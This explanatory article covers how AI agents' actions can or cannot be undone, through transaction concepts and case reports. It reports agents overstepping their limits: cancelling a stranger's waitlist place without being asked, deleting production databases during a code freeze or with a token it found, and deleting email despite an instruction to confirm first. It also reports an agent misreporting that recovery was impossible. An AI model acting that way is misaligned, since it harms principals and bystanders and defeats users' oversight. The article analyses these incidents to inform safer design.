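# Reversing the actions of AI agents, and the lack of undo in consumer software

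## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. People use agents to book appointments, buy goods, clear out mailboxes, edit documents and change settings. The agent usually works through accounts that belong to the person who gave the instruction, so its mistakes take effect as if that person had made them. Depending on the software, a deleted document may stay in a recycle bin for a month, while a cancelled reservation may go to someone else within seconds. Mistakes can also harm other people, as when one agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

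A word processor undoes an edit by stepping back through the recent document history it keeps in its own memory. This kind of undo is poorly suited to agents. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate several applications through their screens, contrasts ordinary undo, which reverts local memory, with changes made across applications, which have lasting external effects that restoring the local state does not reverse.

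### From a request to a committed change

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any operation that a developer has made available to the model, such as searching a calendar or writing to a file. According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names one operation and its details, such as "cancel booking 512". Other code, never the model itself, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then issues another call or stops.

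That other code often has to reach a service that another company runs. It does so through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another without going through the screens that people see. A person who cancels a booking on a website may see a box that reads "Are you sure?" and then a banner offering to reverse the cancellation. Both are part of the website's screens, so a program that sends the same cancellation through the API may receive neither.

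The principal is the person or organisation whose accounts and permissions the agent uses. A third party, like the stranger on the waiting list, is anyone the action affects other than the principal or the software's operator.

Every tool call has two easily confused results. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, separates the message returned to the agent from the side effect on the outside system, such as a changed database row or account balance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes the agent's accumulated information from the state of the world. A developer can easily reset the agent by deleting the conversation or restarting the program from an earlier point, but a booking the agent cancelled will stay cancelled.

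It stays cancelled because of how databases make changes permanent. PostgreSQL's *Transactions*, a tutorial for a widely used database system, uses the example of Alice paying Bob $100. The payment needs four separate updates, two to the customers' balances and two to their bank branches' totals, and a failure halfway through would leave the records wrong. So the database groups the updates into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Until the transaction ends, nobody else can see the updates, and a ROLLBACK command cancels all of them. Once the transaction is committed, the changes become visible to others and will survive a crash, according to PostgreSQL's manual page *COMMIT*.

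An agent rarely gets the chance to roll back a database change before it is committed. When PostgreSQL receives a single instruction on its own, it wraps it in a transaction and commits it immediately if it succeeds. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a database tool built for agents that committed each update before returning its result, so a ROLLBACK sent afterwards had no open transaction to cancel.

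Committing a change also doesn't guarantee that it was a good idea. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) discussed transactions "committed erroneously", where the system had no fault to detect and the reason to undo the transaction emerged later, from outside the system. They noted that standard database recovery does not support undoing these transactions. An agent makes this kind of error when it cancels the wrong booking through a valid account with a well-formed request.

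### Four things that "undo" can mean

A database rollback discards changes that haven't been committed. It is the cleanest kind of undo because nobody else has seen the changes. Some mail services offer a rough equivalent by holding an outgoing message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it.

Restoration brings back the exact state from before the action. It requires a copy of the affected data saved beforehand (a captured prior state), which a person or program later writes back. Version histories work this way. Restoration can erase a later write, which is a legitimate change that somebody makes after the agent's action and before the repair. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. Whenever another writer had edited the file in the meantime, restoring the whole saved copy erased those edits.

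An inverse action cancels an earlier one without needing a saved copy of everything, for example by re-adding what the agent removed. In *POLAR*, a system for blocking risky tool calls, Kang, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) start from classical planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance. In classical planning, an action *a* that turns state *s* into *s′* is reversible if some sequence of further actions π turns *s′* back into *s*. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what counts as part of *s*. If a name is taken off a waiting list and added again, the list contains the same names as before. But if *s* includes their order, and the software adds new names at the bottom, the original state has not been restored. Similarly, when Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it, the database kept an empty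 internal table that had not existed before.

Compensation makes up for an action without erasing it. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, wrote that once a transaction commits, only further transactions can alter its effects. If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, the remedy is a second payment. Gray compared this to bookkeeping, where accountants leave the mistake on record, annotate it and add a correcting entry. The design guide Enterprise Integration Patterns gives a banking example, in which reversing a transfer leaves a record of two transfers, one in error and one to offset it. Microsoft's developer guidance likewise warns that compensation does not necessarily return data to its starting state, and that other transactions may have changed the data since. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, used compensation as the basis of a scheme for long jobs that commit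 in stages.

For Waghmare and Sufi, compensation leaves a limited difference that the principal accepts. *Revisable by Design* tests whether the resulting state is acceptable under the user's revised instructions. Both definitions judge the result from the point of view of the person giving orders. A principal might be content with a repaired waiting list on which a stranger has dropped from third place to twentieth, and the repair could pass under either definition, but the stranger would probably not consider it adequate. When an action affects third parties, "compensated" may therefore mean only that the principal is satisfied.

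An action is irreversible if no available means can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the action's effects. Gray described a related category, "real" actions, which nobody can undo once they have happened, such as a machine dispensing cash. Gray also illustrated the gap between a record and the world with the story of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth. The string served as a log that let him retrace his steps, but following it back did not revive the Minotaur he had killed.

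### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi, who work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, published their paper in November 2026 to give developers a way of sorting tool calls into five classes of reversibility. The most useful part for a newcomer is their account of when exact restoration is possible at all. It requires that:

1. a full record of the prior state exists, in an accessible version history or in a copy that someone made before the action;
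2. the principal can already write that state back, without another person stepping in;
3. no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

All of these must be true at once. An audit log, which lists who changed what and when, may contain everything needed to reconstruct the old state without letting anyone restore it.

An agent's edit to a private file can be reversed exactly if the program saved a copy first, the principal owns the file and can overwrite it, and nobody else has opened it. This is close to the best case, but small changes in the circumstances can rule it out. Without a saved copy or a version history, the old text may be gone for good. If the file is in a shared folder, a colleague may have read the new version and acted on it, or added a paragraph that a careless restoration would delete. Waghmare and Sufi treat the survival of later work as a separate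 thing to check, since a file can match its starting state perfectly and still have lost work added after the agent's edit.

Charging a card is different because, although the amount, time and merchant are all on file, a buyer whose agent has bought the wrong thing cannot write to the bank's ledger or the merchant's. Someone else has to issue the refund. Outsiders have also received the charge and may have acted on it. The merchant may have shipped the goods, or the lower balance may have caused another payment to fail. The buyer can hope only for compensation. Even if the principal is the merchant and can issue refunds at will, a refund is a new entry that offsets the old one. That may be entirely adequate, but Waghmare and Sufi caution that the existence of a refund operation does not show that all the consequences are limited.

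With an email, the record is again complete, because the sent folder holds every word, but exact restoration is impossible. The principal can delete the sent copy but does not control the recipient's mailbox, and once the recipient has read the message, deleting every copy would not remove what that person now knows.

Sources disagree on whether undoing an action requires restoring the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. *Task-State Governance* counts a mistaken notification as compensatable because a cancellation message can follow it. Enterprise Integration Patterns gives a similar example, in which a business that has posted the wrong letter phones the customer and asks them to ignore it. Much of the disagreement seems to come from considering different kinds of message.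 A follow-up can repair a wrong meeting time if it arrives before anyone sets out, but it can't repair the disclosure of a medical diagnosis. If a rule must sort messages without weighing their contents, there is good reason to assume the worse case, though this means treating a great many harmless messages as irreversible.

### Reversibility, setting and severity

Whether an operation such as "delete" or "cancel" can be reversed therefore depends on who acts, what their permissions cover, and how much time has passed. An administrator may be able to restore a deleted mailbox that an ordinary user could recover only by asking the administrator. An agent may have permission to delete a file but not to read the backup. An action that was reversible at first may stop being so once the recycle bin empties, the held email is sent, or the next person on the waiting list takes the free place.

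Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts in web forms, closed the tab and then reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting, came back in none of them. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the results do not rank the browsers, but they do show that closing a tab can be harmless or destructive depending on the setting. This complicates schemes that label actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* gives each action available to an agent a reversibility class before the task begins, and the browser tests suggest that such a label has to reflect the setting as well as the name of the tool.

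An action's severity, meaning how much harm it does, is also separate from its reversibility. Suppose an agent moves a private reminder to take heart medication from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. If the principal restores the entry at 7:55 a.m., the change does no harm. At noon the principal can still restore it exactly, but has already missed a dose. If the agent instead sends "see you at six" to the wrong friend, nobody can unsend the message, but it hardly matters. A safeguard that required human approval only for irreversible actions would stop the message and let the reminder change through. Waghmare and Sufi decline to use reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or limiting permissions, noting that even an action with a known remedy can do serious harm before the remedy is applied.

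One could fairly object that the change to the reminder was never reversible, since its consequences include the missed dose. Which consequences should count is unsettled. Almost nothing an agent does is reversible if every downstream consequence counts, but considering only the record ignores a stranger's lost place in a queue once the name is back on the list. Waghmare and Sufi mean their classes to cover consequences as well as records, yet they exclude incidental notifications and concede that the line between those and intended disclosure needs clearer guidance.

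Several kinds of evidence help show whether people can undo an agent's actions, and each suits a different question. A case report can establish that a particular harm happened and how, but not how often such harms occur. Theory can show which actions would be reversible under stated assumptions, but researchers have to inspect real products to find out whether they meet those assumptions. Waghmare and Sufi inspected 536 tools, and they describe their labels as draft judgments rather than measured rates of irreversible behaviour. Measuring rates requires usage data, which record what agents actually do and how often. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. *UndoBench* measures how agents perform on tasks both with and without a fault, so that an agent too weak for the task is not mistaken for one that cannot recover. Trials of purpose-built systems show whether a remedy works on the failures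 its designers tried. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), for example, tests a system that logs each tool call and looks for a compensating action after an error. Law and institutional practice bear on what a person can claim when the record has been corrected but the loss remains.

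## Case report: a stranger removed from a gym waiting list

The gym case took place in Melbourne, apparently in April 2026, and became widely known on 10 August, when Australia's ABC News reported it. The agent's user was Andrew Bird, whom Fox News identified as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian software company. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and to online services. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Bird gave the agent instructions through WhatsApp. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC story, he had already used it for his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

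### The sequence of events

Bird first asked the agent to get him into a popular class. Within minutes, it reported that it could book classes well before the gym normally allowed. It could book them months too early, Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on his employer's website.

He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the Indian Express, following the ABC report, the agent replied after some time that it had removed the person in first place. This moved Bird up to third, though he had not told the agent to remove anybody.

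Bird told the agent to undo the removal. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it replied. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the agent then went through numerous API calls and their authorisation rules to explain why. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the agent said the member would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

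Bird then had the agent draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw. He approved it before it went out, Men's Fitness reported.

### Why the agent could not put the member back

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration, the first of which is a full record of the prior state. The agent had at least part of this record, since it knew the member was in first place and must have been able to identify the member's entry to cancel it. It is unknown whether the agent saved the rest of the entry or whether the gym's software kept a copy. Missing information was probably not the main obstacle.

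The second condition, that the principal can write the old state back, was clearly not met. Men's Fitness reported that the software checked permission when someone created a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled, so Bird's account could remove other people but not add them. This fits Bird's blog post, where he wrote that the agent, in its email, compared the faulty operations with others that enforced authorisation correctly. Even permission to add the member would not have been enough if new entries go to the bottom of the list. To restore the list exactly, the agent needed an operation that puts a named person at a chosen position, and it found none it could use.

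The check that blocked the repair was sensible, because a gym has good reason not to let one customer enrol another, let alone place someone at the head of a queue. The fault lay in the cancellation, which the software allowed without requiring any authority over the other member's entry. Reversing it required more authority than an ordinary customer should have. A permission check on cancellations would have stopped the agent from removing the stranger, but a removal by anyone with the proper permissions would have been just as hard for Bird to reverse.

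Some queueing software lets people recover a lost position. QLess' help page *How Do Customers Rejoin the Line?* explains that a customer removed by accident can return to their previous spot by replying to a text message with the letter J within a time limit that the business sets. After that, they have to start again. UltraSignup's *Adding an Applicant Back to your Waitlist* describes an "Add Back" button for organisers of running races. In these products, the removed person or the organiser restores the place, so an agent working for another customer would still have to ask one of them.

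It is unclear whether the third condition, that no outside party had seen or acted on the change, was met. If someone dropped out of the class after the cancellation, the free place would presumably have gone to the person who had been second, and putting the removed member back at the top of the list would not have given them the place they missed. Bird asked for the reversal as soon as he learned what had happened, so staff may still have had time to repair the list. But he and the news outlets describe the email as a report about the security flaw, and none of them mentions a request to reinstate the member.

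Much of this diagnosis depends on the agent's own description of the API. Bird identified it as a GraphQL API, a common type in which a program sends a structured request to read or change specific data. The agent told him that the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". As evidence, it gave one successful cancellation, which would show that the service accepted one request it should have refused, but not that it would accept all of them.

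Neither the gym nor the software provider has published a technical explanation. Several commenters on Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* guessed that only the web page enforced the booking limits, for example through a calendar that offered only permitted dates, while the server accepted any date. This would explain the early bookings. IBTimes UK presented much the same explanation as fact, but nobody outside the provider is known to have examined the server's code.

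### A test on a live record

The agent described the cancellation as a test, writing, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1." After Bird asked it to reverse the cancellation, the agent apologised and wrote that it should have "used a dry-run approach rather than a live call", according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. A dry run goes through the steps of an operation without committing the result.

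A dry run may not have been available. *Get fit more quickly with AI!* (2026), a post on the blog Status-Q, says that the only real way for the agent to discover the missing check was to try the call. That seems largely right. Documentation may list a cancellation operation, but a server may enforce rules that the documentation leaves out, or fail to enforce rules that it includes. But a successful test is also a real cancellation. The agent could have stopped and told Bird that it suspected a flaw, or someone could have tried the call on a second account whose owner had agreed to it.

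The agent's choice of record also makes it less reassuring to call the cancellation a test. Cancelling the entry of someone behind Bird would have tested the same check, and would have been just as unfair to that person, but it would not have moved him up. The agent chose someone ahead of him and then reported his new position as progress. This doesn't prove that it used the test as a pretext. A language model generates explanations of its own behaviour the way it generates any other text, so they may not reflect what produced the behaviour. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* says cautiously that the agent appeared to have treated the cancellation as a test of what the platform would permit.

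The agent seems to have looked for a way to undo the change only after making it. Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a notice from the government's cyber security agency, recommended that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly where other users may be involved. Bird did not hear about the cancellation until it was too late to refuse it.

### How reliable the account is

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Bird. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two reports: Bird's blog post and the ABC story. It uses the word "reportedly" for the removal. The wider coverage adds little independent support. The Australian Signals Directorate relayed the ABC report without adding evidence, and the OECD has an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted the story in *AI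 Genie in the Wild* (2026), where he quoted the ABC's account and wrote that a hypothetical example from his talks had now happened.

The two original reports also support different parts of the story. In his post, Bird wrote that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waiting list. He didn't mention the person in first place, his own move from fourth to third, or the failed attempt at reversal. Those details come from the ABC, which quoted the agent's messages. Information Age reproduced an ABC image captioned as Bird and the agent discussing the technical side of the hack, so the broadcaster probably saw at least some of the conversation. If the messages are genuine, they are better evidence than Bird's memory alone, but they are still the agent's report of what it did, and confirming it would require the booking service's logs.

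NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reported that the software provider told the ABC it did not discuss specific security matters, which neither confirms nor denies the flaw. Anthropic did not respond to the ABC's request for comment. Bird declined a BBC interview and deleted his post without saying why.

Some readers doubted that the event happened. Information Age quoted the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, whose writer distrusted Bird's claims because Bird sells AI products to businesses. Forum readers who found an archived copy of the post noticed that it lacked some details in the ABC story and thought it read like AI writing. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* said more generally that some stories about rogue agents feel like marketing stunts.

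The style of the post is weak evidence against the story, because someone who has an agent draft a security report might well have one draft a blog post about it. Bird's commercial interest matters more, since the post appeared on his employer's website and argued that AI was becoming strikingly capable. But he turned down the BBC, which someone looking for publicity would have had little reason to do. The post may have been deleted because the story was exaggerated, or because it was true and Bird came to worry about having publicly described unauthorised access to a company's system.

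The events are plausible. Weak permission checks are common in web software, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during testing. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with other agent software, but that the latest models from leading laboratories would usually refuse. It seems more likely than not that the agent did roughly what Bird described, but this judgment is based only on plausibility, without independent confirmation.

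Retellings have introduced further errors. SigmaLive and The Next Web both wrote that the agent cancelled another person's "booking", and OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* gives a similar impression. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* described the agent as kicking someone out of the class. The agent's message, if quoted accurately, shows that the person was only on the waiting list, because it refers to "waitlist position #1". Bird's move from fourth to third doesn't show this, because cancelling a confirmed place could also have moved everyone on the list up by one. The confusion may have started with the same message, which also uses the word "reservations". On this reading, the person removed lost a good chance of a place in the class, not a place they already held.

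Accounts also differ on the date. The BBC gives April, the AI Incident Database gives 30 April, and PBS gives August, which is when the ABC published its story. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) places the incident a week before Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins, which implies the middle of the year. April is more credible, because Bird's post describes the flaws and mentions, as that week's news, Anthropic's early April announcement of its Mythos model.

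If the account is true, it shows that an agent on an everyday errand can harm a stranger in a way its user cannot reverse. It also identifies a cause that developers can look for in other booking systems, which is that joining is guarded but cancelling is not. A single case can't show how many systems have this fault or how often agents exploit it. It also can't show how another model would have responded to Bird's question, or whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do the same thing again.

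### The removed member

Nobody has publicly identified the person removed from the waiting list, who had been next in line for a place in the class. IBTimes UK found nothing in the account to suggest that anyone had told them why their entry disappeared. Rejoining would have put them behind everyone already waiting, including Bird. It is unknown whether they noticed in time to rejoin, or whether a place ever came free.

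## Other case reports: deleted data, lost files and messages already sent

The agent in the gym case changed another company's records. In most of the other well-known cases, agents damaged their own principal's data, and several of those principals got everything back. Recovery depended on whether a copy had survived the agent's command and whether someone who could use it knew it existed.

### Two company databases

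In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held live business data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Instructions were his only safeguard because Replit could not enforce a freeze and the app's test and live versions shared one database.

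Replit already had a way to reverse the deletion. It saved checkpoints of each project, and The Stack quoted a description of the rollback function that explicitly included database changes. But the agent told Lemkin that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July, a day after announcing the deletion on X, Lemkin wrote in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which probably means he started the rollback himself. No account identifies a record that stayed lost. The rollback affected the whole development environment, however, so it would also have discarded any work done since the checkpoint.

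Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, later said that the agent had hallucinated, meaning that it had made a false statement with no basis. SaaStr wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. This is plausible, since someone who thinks data is gone has little reason to look for it. Replit responded by having the agent search the documentation and by separating test databases from live ones.

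At PocketOS, in April 2026, the agent's user had better reason to think the data was gone. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding program, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a version of the system meant for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, on Crane's machine and used it to delete the production database with one API call in about nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

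The backups disappeared too. Crane wrote in his original post, copied on Readwise, that Railway stored a volume's backups on the same volume, and that its documentation said wiping the volume would delete them. His most recent other backup was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that some rental companies could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

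Reports differ on how much data was recovered. Techzine wrote that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, records "significant data loss". Both fit what Crane knew when he published his post on Saturday 25 April, the day after the deletion. On Sunday he announced that the data was back. According to Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got it restored within 30 minutes. Cooper gave the same figure. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all its data.

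The evidence therefore best supports a full recovery. Crane's confirmation is more persuasive than Railway's because Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery, while Crane had been publicly blaming the company and had contacted lawyers. The 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane got in touch directly. Crane wrote that he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the outage seems to have passed before anyone began the successful repair.

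Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab also wrote that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, which suggests that some may still have existed. He did not say which copy the staff used. In either case, Crane could not restore the data without Railway's help.

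Deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately. Cooper said the agent had used a legacy endpoint, an older entry point to the API, that lacked the delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. It also promised to review how customers create tokens, because the easiest option had given the token the agent used access to the whole account. Abdelwahab wrote that the same thing could not happen again, but the new delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days.

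### Files, mail and a television season

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recovered deleted files much more easily in November 2026. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, the agent told him that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history.

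In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described how another developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror, or duplicate, of his project. The agent, which addressed him as Craig, wrote its own clean-up script. According to 24 Kanal's Russian-language report, *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, the mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead elsewhere on the computer. The script followed them into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from work that Craig had told the agent not to touch.

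Craig's project used Git, a program that records successive versions of files so that developers can return to earlier ones. But Git kept this history in a folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of that too. A list of file names survived, but not the contents. Craig admitted that he had not been properly using GitHub, an online service that could have held a separate copy. This account comes from a single Reddit post that has since been deleted, so its details are less reliable than those of the PocketOS case.

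In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, watched an OpenClaw agent delete her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using, PC Gamer reported. Her screenshots showed her trying messages such as "do not do that", but another user pointed out that sending just the word "stop" would have ended the task. Yue blamed overconfidence, because the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. It is not known whether she recovered the email.

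24 Kanal wrote that the agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails, but neither outlet reported whether Yue got them back. Archiving usually moves a message out of the inbox without deleting it, and many mail services keep deleted messages in a bin for a while, so she may have lost nothing. Even then, the delay in stopping the agent would have left her with more messages to restore.

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported a much larger loss. Its sources said an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. According to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, which relayed the report, several hundred days of work were lost.

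It is doubtful that an agent was responsible. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, another Russian-language report, gives the order of the official statements. The broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing about the AI explanation. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own. TV4 later said its investigation blamed the "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* attributes the phrase "human factor" to Lindqvist. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* described her as stopping short of ruling out AI entirely. Human error doesn't rule out a deletion by an agent, since someone could have given an agent access it should not have had. But TV4's named official contradicts anonymous sources,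 and nobody has published technical evidence, so the case is poor evidence about agents.

The Mastiff case shows what happens when a backup fails. Nobody has explained why the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could start again, and the re-edited season may be just as good. But re-editing cannot recover the lost working days, and TV4 postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

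### Messages that reached other people

In late January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave iMessage access to an OpenClaw agent he had previously used to send himself a daily news digest. The agent then sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and also messaged random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The article doesn't mention any messages being recalled. Boyd could apologise, which might be enough for a burst of unwanted texts, though the recipients would still have lost the time they spent reading them.

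Rubrik sells software for reversing agents' changes, but Devvret Rishi, who manages its AI products, told IT Brew that actions outside an organisation's own "four walls of control" are harder to undo.

The same difficulty arose at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic's October report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

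The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* pointed out that the page described no suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the optional contact fields blank. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible given the task, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it.

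As far as the police know, no detective read the tip. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They did not explain why it was marked as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the automated testing, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. It told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

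Anthropic said that the incident had minimal real-world impact, and the police account supports this. But the spam marking had prevented the harm long before Anthropic knew there was anything to correct. If investigators had acted on the tip in July, a retraction in October could have corrected the file, but not returned their time or undone an unwarranted visit to someone's home. Similarly, 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department website were incomplete and nobody processed them, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*.

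### What made recovery possible

In the cases where data was recovered, a person had to start or carry out the repair. Lemkin used Replit's rollback, Baude used Dropbox, and Crane had to wait for Railway's staff. This pattern may partly reflect which cases get reported, since users have little reason to report an agent that deletes a file, notices the mistake and restores it.

Backups failed when the command that deleted the data could delete them too. This happened to the Git history inside Craig's project and, as far as Crane could tell, to the backups on PocketOS's volume. The useful copies were in Dropbox's version history, Replit's checkpoints and Railway's own backups, which those commands could not delete. Even a backup stored in another building is not safe from an agent whose token can delete both copies. Mastiff's backup may have failed for a different reason.

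An agent's statement about what can be undone is weak evidence. Replit's agent wrongly said recovery was impossible, while Baude's agent correctly suggested Dropbox. Nobody has independently checked the gym agent's claim that it could not add the stranger back. These cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show that an agent can be confidently wrong about a recovery option its own platform provides. An agent often cannot inspect the systems that determine whether recovery is possible, but a language model can still give a definite answer.

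Giving the agent better documentation, as Replit did, solves only part of the problem. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted all its backups. An agent that had read this could reasonably have told Crane that his data was gone, and it would have been wrong. Documentation usually covers what customers can do for themselves, which may be less than the provider's staff can do, so it makes sense to ask the provider before starting to rebuild, whatever the agent says.

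The opposite mistake can do more damage, because an agent that wrongly believes it can reverse a deletion, or that the deletion will affect only test data, has less reason to stop and ask. The PocketOS agent made this kind of mistake when it assumed its command would affect only the staging environment.

### Which cases become public

News reports are a poor guide to how often people recover from an agent's mistakes. People who restore a file from the recycle bin in ten seconds rarely post about it, and journalists rarely cover such posts. Crane's account of losing his whole database received more than 6.8 million views within days. Baude's post received over two million even though he recovered everything, but his story of a deleted syllabus and a chatbot's apology was unusually entertaining.

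Timing adds to the bias, because people tend to post while their data is missing, and not every retelling includes later corrections. Live Science described the PocketOS deletion without mentioning the recovery, and the OECD entry still lists the data as lost.

Other harms go unreported because nobody notices them. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them. A stranger who receives an odd message may never find out that an agent was involved, and the agent's user may not know either. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often data is lost for good and miss many smaller harms to third parties.

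The table compares the cases. "Not reported" means that the accounts discussed above do not give the detail.

| Case | Action | Recovery path | Who controlled it | Time to recover | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | Rollback to a checkpoint | Lemkin, using Replit's platform | About a day | No lost records reported |
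| PocketOS and Railway, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume holding the live database | Backups held by Railway | Railway's staff | More than 30 hours, including about 30 minutes after direct contact | No data, according to Railway; rental companies lost working time |
| Baude's files, November 2026 | Deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Dropbox version history | Baude | Not reported | Nothing |
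| Craig's project, September 2026 | Deleted 48,218 working files and most of the Git history | None found | Nobody | No recovery reported | The files' contents, according to a deleted post |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Deleted and archived hundreds of emails | Not reported; possibly a mail bin | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (TV4 denies AI was the cause) | Finished edit disappeared from a server | Re-editing the raw footage | Mastiff | Premiere moved to 2027 | The original edit and several hundred days of work |
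| Boyd's messages, January 2026 | Sent more than 500 messages, some to random contacts | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | Recipients' time and attention |
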